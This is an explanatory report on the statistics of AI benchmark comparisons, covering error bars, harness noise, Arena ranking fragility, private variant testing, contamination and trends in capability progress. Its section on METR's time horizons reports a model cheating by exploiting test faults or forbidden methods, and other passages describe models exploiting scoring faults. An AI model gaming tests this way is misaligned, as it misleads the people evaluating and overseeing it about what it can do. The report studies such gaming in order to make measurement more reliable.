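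A standard formula from survey research explains most of the increase. If each group has *m* questions and a share ρ of the variance lies between groups, the variance of the score grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Here *m* is 10 and ρ is about 0.74, so the factor is 7.7. By this formula, the hundred related questions give a score about as precise as 13 independent ones would.

Programming tasks from the same project are much less alike. The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects, but the project typically accounts for about 3% of the variance in results. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as precise an estimate as 26 tasks chosen at random.

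Qiu also found that clustered errors fail when a test has few groups, because it then contains too little information about how much groups differ. Qiu's version resampled whole groups to produce 95% intervals, which contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% of the time with two software projects, and never with one project. Estimating the differences between groups from earlier results worked much better, and ten previous submissions to SWE-bench Verified were enough.

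### Small tests and long tables

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that relying on it is unsafe with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true success rate 95% of the time contained it 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller tests.

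The formula is most obviously wrong for scores of 0% or 100%. If a model solves all 20 tasks on a test, *p*(1 − *p*) is zero, so the interval has no width and the model appears certain to solve any such task. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula designed for proportions, or a simple Bayesian one. Both give a range of 84% to 100% here.

The more tests a table reports, the more likely it is that at least one difference will pass the 5% threshold by chance. If two equally good models take fourteen independent tests, the number in Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2, that probability is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the requirement from 1.96 standard errors to 2.9. In the 500-question example, the newer release would then need a lead of 3.2 points.

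Several small leads can also add up to strong evidence. A model that leads by one standard error on each of fourteen independent tests has no significant lead on any of them, but its combined lead is 3.7 standard errors. Counting wins ignores how strong the evidence for each win is. Miller's paper opens with an invented case in which one model wins two tests out of three, but after pairing and clustering, only the other model's win is significant, because that test has 5,000 questions.

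Picking the best of several results, as OpenAI does with effort settings, tends to inflate a score. If six equally good settings were each run once, and scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the best of the six would on average be 1.9 points above the model's true score. Reporting every setting or choosing one in advance would avoid this.

### Faulty tasks and unequal conditions

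Using ten times as many questions would reduce the standard error in the worked example from 1.1 points to 0.35, but it wouldn't correct errors in the answer key. If 5% of the answers in the key to a 500-question test are wrong, 25 questions are affected, and the newer release leads by only 10 questions. MMLU and SWE-bench Pro have both had error rates above 5%.

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Some instructions demanded too much detail, some checks were too loose, and some tasks broke when outside software changed. After repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their ranking hardly changed (correlation 0.958). The defects therefore matter little for ranking agents on one version of the test, but they can greatly distort a comparison between a new model's score on the repaired version and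 an old model's score on the original.

An agent's score can also depend on the computer it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports results for one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, from strict limits to none. At the strictest setting, the system stopped any task that even briefly exceeded its memory allowance, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. With no limits, 0.5% failed for that reason, and the model scored 6 points higher.

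Raising resources to about three times the recommended level mostly prevented crashes on tasks the model would have failed anyway. Raising them further let the model use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages. Tight limits therefore favor models that write lean code, while loose limits favor models that rely on heavy tools. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends skepticism about any lead below 3 points unless the test conditions match. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0.

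The harness usually matters more, and can change scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15%. The interface through which a harness reaches a model can also affect scores. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's report that using its newer interface raised SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 3%, and MiniMax's report of a 23-point gain on tau-bench, a test with simulated users. Some services that host open models cut answers short or reject requests when they are busy, and an evaluator may count those failures against the model.

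Missing tasks can have the same effect as wrong ones. OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solved 70% of the 477 could have scored anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set.

Reasoning effort can have the largest effect of all, and raising it more than tripled GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. Two runs with the same named setting may still differ in effort, because some harnesses adjust it in ways that evaluators can't see or correct, as Epoch AI notes in its description of Terminal-Bench.

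Limits on length also matter because an agent that runs out of tokens or turns fails the task. Published evaluations of SWE-bench Pro have allowed between 50 and 250 turns. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such limits in 61 published set-ups. Of these, 69% didn't give a token budget, 77% didn't give a time limit and 93% didn't give a limit on turns. More than half didn't give the number of runs per task.

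### Developers' scores and independent reruns

Epoch AI reran GPQA Diamond for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and found no significant difference from the published scores, even though developers choose most of these conditions themselves and could pick ones that raise their scores. The largest gaps were 2.8 points for Llama 4 Maverick, whose published score was higher, and 2.7 for Mistral Large, whose published score was lower and came from an outside evaluator.

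This is good evidence against large exaggerations but weaker evidence against small ones. Epoch AI's standard errors of 2 to 3 points include chance variation from which questions are on the test. The developer's score and Epoch AI's score come from the same 198 questions, so that variation cancels out and a stricter comparison was possible. Six of the seven developers' published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points, though this could be chance. GPQA Diamond is also a multiple-choice test, with far fewer conditions to vary than a test of agents.

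Published scores for the same model on the same benchmark can differ by several points or more. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a technical report on training an open model, lists three published scores for Qwen3.5-122B on a mathematics competition, ranging from 89.48% to 92.92%. For GPT-OSS-120B on Multi-challenge, Nvidia reports 58.29, while the benchmark's own leaderboard lists 45.34. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes automatically flagging any two reports of a model's score that differ by more than 5% of the scale. This rule would flag the 13-point gap for GPT-OSS-120B but miss the 3.4-point gap for Qwen3.5-122B, even though many new releases improve by less than 3.4 points.

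### How often comparisons are like for like

*The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open models. Only eight reran the rival models under a single set-up. Twenty-two copied some or all of the rival scores from other reports, sometimes because the developer could not run the rival model. Eight included a third-party evaluation.

Comparisons over longer periods have even less evidence behind them. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public evidence on 62 selected systems up to August 12, 2026. It checked whether the measurements needed for matched comparisons existed, but didn't count the comparisons themselves. Only seven systems had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. None of the 35 open models had a time horizon, and 19 of the 27 closed models had no compute estimate. METR's program supplied 73% of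 the quantitative results, so an error common to METR's tasks would affect most of the record. Because the sample isn't a census, the percentages might differ with other systems.

Costa also compared seven systems' results on METR's 2025 suite and on Time Horizon 1.1. Each doubling on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, so a model with twice another's horizon on the old tasks would have about 2.3 times its horizon on the new ones. The interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39 doublings, just above the value of 1 that would mean no change in scale. Detecting a 10% change in the scale would take about 31 systems with results on both versions. A developer or evaluator that revises a test would therefore have to run many older models on the new version, not just the current leaders.

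### Two votes in 57,477

Preference rankings avoid some of these problems, since Arena shows both models the same prompt and collects thousands of votes. The top places can still depend on very few of those votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looks for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Its method estimates each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and recalculates the whole ranking to confirm that the leader changes.

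| Ranking | Votes | Removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version. In both votes, it had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets have a large influence because the Bradley–Terry model adjusts ratings more when a result is more surprising. If a model should win 90% of its battles against an opponent, a loss affects its rating nine times as much as a win.

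The result mainly shows that the two versions were practically tied. It doesn't mean that the ranking changes from day to day, because two votes removed at random would almost never be those two. Basketball ratings are similarly fragile, since removing 17 of 109,892 games is enough to change the top team. But Huang and colleagues also found cases where Arena's more cautious ranking, which takes intervals into account, had a single leader that lost this status when a few votes were removed. MT-bench was much more robust, perhaps because it uses expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions, though it also compares only six models. Arena now has far more votes, but new leaders often have only a few thousand each.

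### What to report

When comparing two releases, both models should first take the same version of the test under the same conditions. The report should name the exact models, the harness, the effort setting, and the limits on tokens, turns, time and memory. If each model uses its own developer's harness, a second result with a shared harness, like those ARC Prize publishes, would show how much of the lead comes from the harness. The report should label copied scores and cite their source. It should also count crashes, refusals, missing tasks and requests that went to a fallback model separately, because readers may disagree about whether they are the model's fault.

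A published comparison should give the number of questions, independent groups and runs. It should also include an interval for the gap itself, calculated question by question, because two separate error bars don't show how much of the chance variation the models share. Wang asks benchmark owners to publish the result of every question, ideally for several runs, which would let outsiders make comparisons that the developer left out. A developer should also list every test it ran, including those on which the new model did worse.

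In the worked example, the newer release scored 2.0 points higher on 500 independent questions, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 4.1. Each release was run once, with identical settings. The two releases differed on 30 questions, and the newer one answered 20 of those correctly.

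## What happens when developers and models aim at the measure

A newer model can outscore an older one on the same test, under identical conditions and by far more than chance would explain, without being more capable. This can happen when its developer has worked on raising the score itself, which error bars don't account for. Goodhart's law, which critics of AI leaderboards often cite, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

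A score can rise faster than ability in at least four ways. A developer can test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. It can train the model on the kind of task a test contains. The test's own questions can end up in the training data (contamination). And the model can exploit a fault in the scoring instead of doing the task. Training on a kind of task is the hardest to judge, because a model that practices programming problems may also become a better programmer.

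### Llama 4

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417 for one of them, Maverick. That put it above GPT-4o and slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Testers soon noticed that the Maverick on Arena wasn't the one Meta had released, though Meta had mentioned using an "experimental chat version". Arena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a custom model optimized for human preference.

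The Decoder reported that the experimental version fell from second place to fifth when Arena adjusted for length and formatting. Arena then tested the downloadable version, which came 32nd, below models that had been available for some time, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The customization therefore probably changed more than the answers' length and formatting.

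Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder reported. Suppose one variant scores 80 on coding and 60 on chat, and another scores 65 and 78. A table that lists 80 and 78 shows a pair of scores that neither variant achieves.

### The best of ten

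A developer can benefit from testing several versions without customizing any of them. Suppose it submits ten equally good versions to Arena, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, which takes about 1,200 votes per version. The probability that all ten ratings are less than *x* standard errors too high is Φ(*x*)¹⁰, where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x*. This probability is one half when Φ(*x*) is 0.933, which makes *x* 1.5. So there is an even chance that the highest rating will be at least 15 points too high. On average it will be 15.4 points too high, which is about the gap between first and third place in Arena's text ranking at the end of November 2026.

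| Equally good versions tested | Average exaggeration of the best rating |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 points |
| 5 | 11.6 points |
| 10 | 15.4 points |
| 27 | 20.0 points |
| 50 | 22.5 points |

If the versions differ in quality, some of the gain is real. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, the same as the measurement error. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or 14.1, and the best of ten will on average be 21.8 points above the typical version. Half of the variance comes from real differences in quality, so on average about 11 points of that lead are real.

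Votes collected after the winner's release reduce the exaggeration. If Arena keeps the winner's 1,200 test votes in the first example and adds 2,000 new ones, the exaggeration falls from 15.4 points to 5.8. If Arena discards the test votes and counts only the new ones, the exaggeration averages zero.

### Twenty-seven private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers have used this opportunity very unequally. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, a developer with its own models on Arena. They started the study after noticing that one of those models seemed to appear less often than its competitors. They combined records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

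The public records leave out unreleased models. To find them, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. Models sometimes get this wrong, so the counts are approximate. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard before the release of Llama 4 and another 16 on the vision leaderboard. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none. If Meta's 27 variants had been equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, luck alone would have raised the highest score by about 20 points.

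Singh and colleagues tried the strategy themselves. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. That gap is about 1.1 standard errors, which is ordinary chance variation. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors that probably reflects some real difference.

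In a simulation with more variants, testing 20 raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary box in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10. Both results depend on how much the variants' scores vary. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than chance variation in a typical rating.

The audit also found large differences in access to data. A developer that serves its own model on Arena sees every prompt the model receives, so more battles mean more examples of what voters ask. The researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) had received 29.7% between them. On its busiest day, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from Reka, a startup.

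Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. They included 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones. Singh and colleagues simulated the consequences with four models whose strengths differed between two kinds of task. Model B, for example, beat model D 90% of the time on one kind and 20% on the other. The mix of tasks changed halfway through 2,000 battles, and retiring D at that point produced a different ranking from keeping it.

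### Arena's reply

LMArena rejected most of the findings, and its strongest objection concerns the size of the advantage from private testing. It pointed out that the researchers had chosen the variance in their simulation, so the gain of 100 points does not measure the advantage on Arena itself. By its own analysis, a developer that tests 50 variants gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain shrinks toward zero as new votes arrive. The calculation above gives about 14 points for 50 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each, so Arena's estimate is plausible in that case. A gain of 11 points can still move a model up several places where scores are close.

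Arena also noted that the identical copies had overlapping intervals. This is correct but doesn't answer the criticism, because picking the higher of two noisy scores inflates the result.

Arena replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, including vision models, which was two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But it also promised to state explicitly that every developer could test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier policy hadn't made this clear.

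The dispute about data is partly about definitions. Arena objected to the claim that open-source models had only 8.8% of the data and put the share for all open models at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' 8.9% covers only models they classed as fully open-source. Adding their 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena said that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, and that the largest companies tend to have several of the best.

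Arena also defended private testing in principle, writing in a statement quoted by The Decoder that if testing and data help developers satisfy millions of people, "that's a positive thing". This is a fair defense of private testing as a way to choose a product, but it doesn't justify using the same votes to choose the winner and to advertise its score.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score permanently and limit how many variants a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. They also asked it to retire open and proprietary models at equal rates, pair models in ways that reduce uncertainty in the ranking, and list every retired model.

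Arena agreed to list retired models. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. The policy now in force, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, applies a similar "preliminary" label to any model tested anonymously before its release, regardless of the number of variants. But it requires only "enough" new votes, and doesn't specify how many that is or whether earlier votes still count.

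Arena still lets developers test multiple variants, see the scores privately and withdraw a model during testing, and it gives them conversation data from those tests. To prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 case, Arena requires a developer that wants a score before a model's full public release to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

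The new rules should prevent a company from advertising a score for a model it never releases. They reduce but don't eliminate the advantage of testing several variants and choosing the best, and readers still can't see how many variants a developer tried. It is safest to ignore small leads while a score is preliminary.

### Training towards the test

A developer with many Arena conversations can also use them to train its next model. Singh and colleagues measured the effect by training three copies of a small model in the same way, except that 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples came from Arena battles. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with an AI model judging the answers instead of human voters.

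| Share of Arena data | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

On Arena's scale, the increase in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% corresponds to about 205 points. MMLU scores fell slightly, so the training improved the answers to Arena-like prompts without improving general knowledge.

LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses no human votes and so can't show how much a model would gain on the live site. The real gain could well be smaller, but there probably is one, because people often ask the same things and a developer can train its model on questions very similar to next month's. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

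Developers could also train models for METR's tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that a public paper describes the topic of each task in the main source of METR's suite. Most of the tasks lasting between about one and four hours were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering, and a developer could buy or generate similar ones for training. So few tasks fell in that range in 2025 that one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's time horizon.

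The author doesn't accuse any company of doing this. Developers have good commercial reasons to train models on programming and machine learning, and that training would raise the horizon even if they never thought about METR. A longer horizon might then reflect real progress in those fields but little progress elsewhere. One way to check is to test the model on a related skill that its developer had less reason to train it on, as Singh and colleagues did with MMLU.

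### Public tests against private ones

Contamination is easier to measure, at least in principle. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends testing each model on the public questions and on an equally difficult unpublished set. The public score minus the private score is the inflation gap. The difference between two models' gaps is what matters when comparing them. If model A scores 80% on the public set and 74% on the private one, while model B scores 78% and 77%, A leads by two points on the public set but trails by three on the private one.

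In a 2024 experiment described in the same work, researchers built a private counterpart to a public question-answering test and used four statistical checks to confirm that the two were hard to tell apart. Some of the 20 models they tested scored as much as 16 points higher on the public test.

More recent results are mixed. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well models use software tools, has 500 public tasks and 500 private ones. Models scored between 0.8 points lower and 9.6 points higher on the public tasks than on the private ones. The average gap was 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for open-source models.

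These gaps may have causes other than contamination. Splitting 1,000 tasks at random could easily make one half a few points easier, and every model would then have a positive gap. An easier half can't explain why OpenAI's average gap is more than twice that of the open-source models, but each group had few models, and a developer's models may suit one set of tasks better. The benchmark's creators treat the gaps as a reason to investigate. Even so, a 4.6-point difference between groups is larger than the lead reported for many new releases.

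*GIM* (2026), a test of problems that combine several kinds of thinking, found almost no gap between ability estimates from public and private questions. Across 47 combinations of models and settings, the two estimates had a correlation of about 0.97 and typically differed by less than their standard error. This is good evidence that no model had a special advantage on the public questions, but weaker evidence that no model had any advantage at all. If the difficulty estimates come from the same models' answers, as is common in item response theory, an advantage shared by every model makes the public questions look easier without making any model look more capable.

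*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cautions that the 16-point gap on the question-answering test doesn't establish a similar gap for large programming projects. But there is direct evidence that models have seen programming tasks in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks in SWE-bench Verified in up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original programmers' fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks.

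OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks it considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points on the 500-task benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). Contamination may not explain the whole rise, since GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the answers and older models may have solved some of the same tasks. But OpenAI found serious flaws in about 82 tasks, so a model with no prior knowledge of the tasks would struggle to score much above 84%. Near that limit, the easiest way for a model to gain points is to have seen the answers.

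### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task as intended.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
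|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. By a rule of thumb of five ECI points per doubling, that would be 23 points, more than the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

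The same results can give such different horizons depending on how cheating runs are counted. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solving four properly, failing two and cheating successfully on four. Its success rate is 40% if the cheating runs count as failures, 67% (four out of six) if they are excluded and 80% if they count as successes. The last two rates are above 50%, so they push the estimated horizon beyond the length of these tasks. METR's suite has few longer tasks to limit the estimate. The Decoder noted that only five of the 228 tasks last 16 hours or more.

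Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. It also introduces a bias if models cheat mostly on tasks they can't solve, because the remaining tasks are then easier for them. Counting cheating as failure can introduce the opposite bias, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating.

For a customer, 11.3 hours is the most relevant of the three figures, because a result obtained by cheating is usually worthless. Someone assessing what a dangerous model could do also needs to know whether it could have succeeded without cheating. METR concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. The ECI supports this, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 11 points above GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over three and a half hours. At five points per doubling,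 that gives a rough estimate of 17 hours, which is much closer to 11 hours than to 270.

METR believes the wording of the instructions also affects how often models cheat. Two evaluators using the same tasks and scoring rules could therefore measure different time horizons because one prohibited cheating more clearly.

### How exposed each measure is

| Measure | Easiest way to inflate it | Main protection |
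|---|---|---|
| A public benchmark | Contamination, or training on similar questions | Comparison with private questions |
| A pooled index | Training for many popular tests, or publishing only good scores | A single inflated test has little influence |
| Arena votes | Testing many variants, or training for voters' taste | New prompts and new votes |
| A time horizon | Cheating, or practice on the few long tasks' topics | People review suspicious runs |
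| Graded real work | Polished work that hides mistakes | Unpublished tasks and expert graders |

A single public benchmark is usually the most vulnerable to inflated scores, because anyone can study its questions and there are no other scores to dilute the error. Pooling benchmarks reduces the effect of a problem with any one of them. Inflating every score by 10 points can add about 5 points to a model's ECI, but if only one of ten equally informative tests were inflated, the error would be about half a point. Pooling gives no protection when a developer trains for the whole set of popular tests, because the average then rises too.

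Contamination is a smaller problem on Arena than on a fixed test, but anything that pleases voters counts as improvement. Rankings based on users' behavior can also create bad incentives. One of Arena's measures for AI agents originally scored how quickly a model recovered after a failed command, so a model that never failed got no credit. Another rewarded models for fixing mistakes after a user's correction, so models that made more mistakes had more chances to score. Arena changed both measures in fall 2026.

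Real work is harder to game because the grader looks at the product. The tasks Epoch AI took from its own staff also had no public answer key that a model could have learned. But realistic tests can lose this advantage once they become well known, and a model that grades the work may have weaknesses that another model can exploit.

### What the remedies cost

Private tests are the usual answer to contamination. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to study whether private tests also bring scores closer to what customers want. The simulation had six developers, 51 groups of customers, four kinds of funder, an evaluator, a regulator and the press. Over 40 simulated months, developers decided where to spend their budgets, and customers chose models partly by their scores. Each benchmark rewarded a hidden mix of six skills. The researchers compared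 a model's score on each benchmark with the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best matched that mix.

Making all 13 benchmarks private narrowed the gap between score and satisfaction on ten and widened it on three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap widened on those three because the simulated private tests rewarded a slightly different mix of skills. Suppose a public clinical test weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35%, and a model scores 40 on knowledge and 60 on reasoning, for a total of 47. If the private version weights the two skills equally, the same model scores 50, although doctors find it no more useful.

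When Dave and colleagues kept the same mix of skills in the private tests, the pattern disappeared. In the runs where simple rules controlled the developers, between 93% and 96% of the change came directly from the different scoring, and hardly any came from developers working on different skills. The finding therefore depends heavily on an assumption built into the simulation, and the researchers present it as a hypothesis to test on real leaderboards. It is still useful to anyone who builds a private test, because keeping questions secret doesn't guarantee that they measure the right thing.

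Secrecy also has practical drawbacks. Outsiders can't look for faulty questions, and the evaluator has to send the questions to whoever runs the model. For open models, METR looks for a hosting company that keeps no data from its private tasks.

Replacing questions regularly avoids some of these problems but takes a lot of work. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI's automated filter flagged 286 tasks as potentially broken, and five engineers reviewed each one, for a total of 1,430 reviews on a benchmark that had been in use for less than a year. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, the model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had checks so loose that an incomplete solution could pass.

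Reading the records of a model's work can reveal cheating that doesn't show in the final score, but it takes time. The roughly 1,000 runs in a METR evaluation could in theory finish in about a day, but the whole process takes much longer, partly because of these reviews and technical failures. Reviewers also have to decide where clever problem-solving ends and cheating begins. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of rule changed the result far more than most new releases do.

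Independent runs are the best protection against selective publication, because the evaluator can report every result. They don't help with contamination if the evaluator uses the same public questions, because a model that has memorized the answers will reproduce them no matter who runs the test. They also depend on the developer's cooperation when a model isn't yet public. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its report. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information. It warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

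## Whether progress has sped up

The pace of progress depends only on models' release dates and the differences between their scores. A developer that inflated every model's score by the same five points would mislead people about how good its models are, but not about how quickly they improve. However, the differences between scores are the least reliable part of most measures, so the choice of measure matters more for judging pace than for ranking models.

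People who say AI progress has sped up may be referring to either of two changes. The first began in 2024, around when reasoning models arrived, and appears in several developers' results. The second began around October 2025, and the main evidence for it comes from inside Anthropic.

### One line or two

The usual test starts from a chart of scores against dates. An analyst fits one straight line to the points, then a line that can bend once:

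score = *a* + *bt* + *c* × max(0, *t* − *k*)

Here *t* is the time and *k* is the date of the bend. The last term is zero before *k*, so the slope is *b* before the bend and *b* + *c* after it. The acceleration is the later slope divided by the earlier one.

Suppose the best score rises by 8 points a year for 18 months and then by 14 points a year, an acceleration of 1.75.

| Month | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
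|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 130 | 134 | 138 | 142 | 149 | 156 | 163 |
| Best single line | 128.1 | 133.6 | 139.1 | 144.6 | 150.1 | 155.6 | 161.1 |

The single line rises by 11 points a year, and no score is more than 2.6 points away from it. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the intervals for the leading models reached about 3 points either side, so no single score would show the change. The evidence is the pattern across the scores, which are above the line at both ends and below it in the middle.

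A bent line never fits worse than a straight one, because the bend can be set to zero. Analysts therefore penalize the extra parameters, or check which line better predicts scores that weren't used to fit it. Before fitting either line, they also have to choose a scale, because squaring the values of a steadily rising series makes it accelerate. For time horizons, they normally use a logarithmic scale, on which exponential growth is a straight line.

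The choice of break date can greatly change the estimated speed-up. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, reports two fits that Anthropic made to its AECI scores. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The slope before the break is nearly the same in both fits, but the slope after the Opus 4.6 break depends mostly on the jump to Mythos Preview, about 8 points in two months.

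### Simulated accelerations

An analyst can let a program search for any point where progress sped up, instead of picking a convenient one. Ho and colleagues tested how well this works with their pooled "Rosetta Stone" scale. They simulated models whose capability suddenly began rising faster, along with benchmarks that got harder at a steady rate. Using only the resulting benchmark scores, they estimated the models' capabilities, fitted a bent line to the leading models and flagged an acceleration if the slope had increased by more than a set factor.

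With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if every model had sped up. Noise affected the delay most. Raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The size of the acceleration had little effect, with an eightfold increase taking almost as long to detect as a doubling.

The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations where nothing changed, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If you initially think there's a 20% chance that the pace has doubled, an alarm should raise your estimate to only about 40%, even if the method never misses a real doubling. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

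When run on real scores up to late 2025, the program placed the break in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or from about 8 to 16 points a year on the ECI scale. This 1.95-fold increase is just under the alarm threshold of 2. But a straight line fitted to the leading models up to September 2024 would have underestimated the following year's scores only slightly, so the break is less clear than it looks from the ratio alone.

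### Shorter doubling times

METR's time horizons show a similar change. METR's 2025 paper estimated that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It added that the pace might have sped up to a doubling every three to five months in 2024, but according to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, only six models supported this. After METR released its larger task suite in January 2026, the post put the doubling time since 2024 at about 3.5 months. METR's update of November 20, 2026, put it at about 3.6 months.

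| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper, main trend | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2025 paper, tentative trend for 2024 | 3 to 5 months | 5- to 16-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, from 2024 | 3.5 months | 11-fold |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Starting from a one-hour horizon, models would reach an 11-hour horizon after two years if the horizon doubled every seven months, and a 100-hour horizon if it doubled every 3.6 months.

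Some of the shortening in the doubling time came from the new tasks rather than new models. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. On METR's old suite, their time horizons were 5.4 and 138 minutes, a doubling every 6.2 months. On the new suite, they were 3.5 and 214 minutes, a doubling every 4.9 months. Errors in the human completion times matter less, unless they grow with the length of the task. In ErnestScribbler's check, such errors changed the doubling time by under 10% when they didn't grow with task length.

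The newest models also have the least certain horizons. Lee gives about 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out six months later. At that rate, horizons double every three months. But METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the doubling time could be anything from six weeks to eight months, even if GPT-5's horizon were known exactly.

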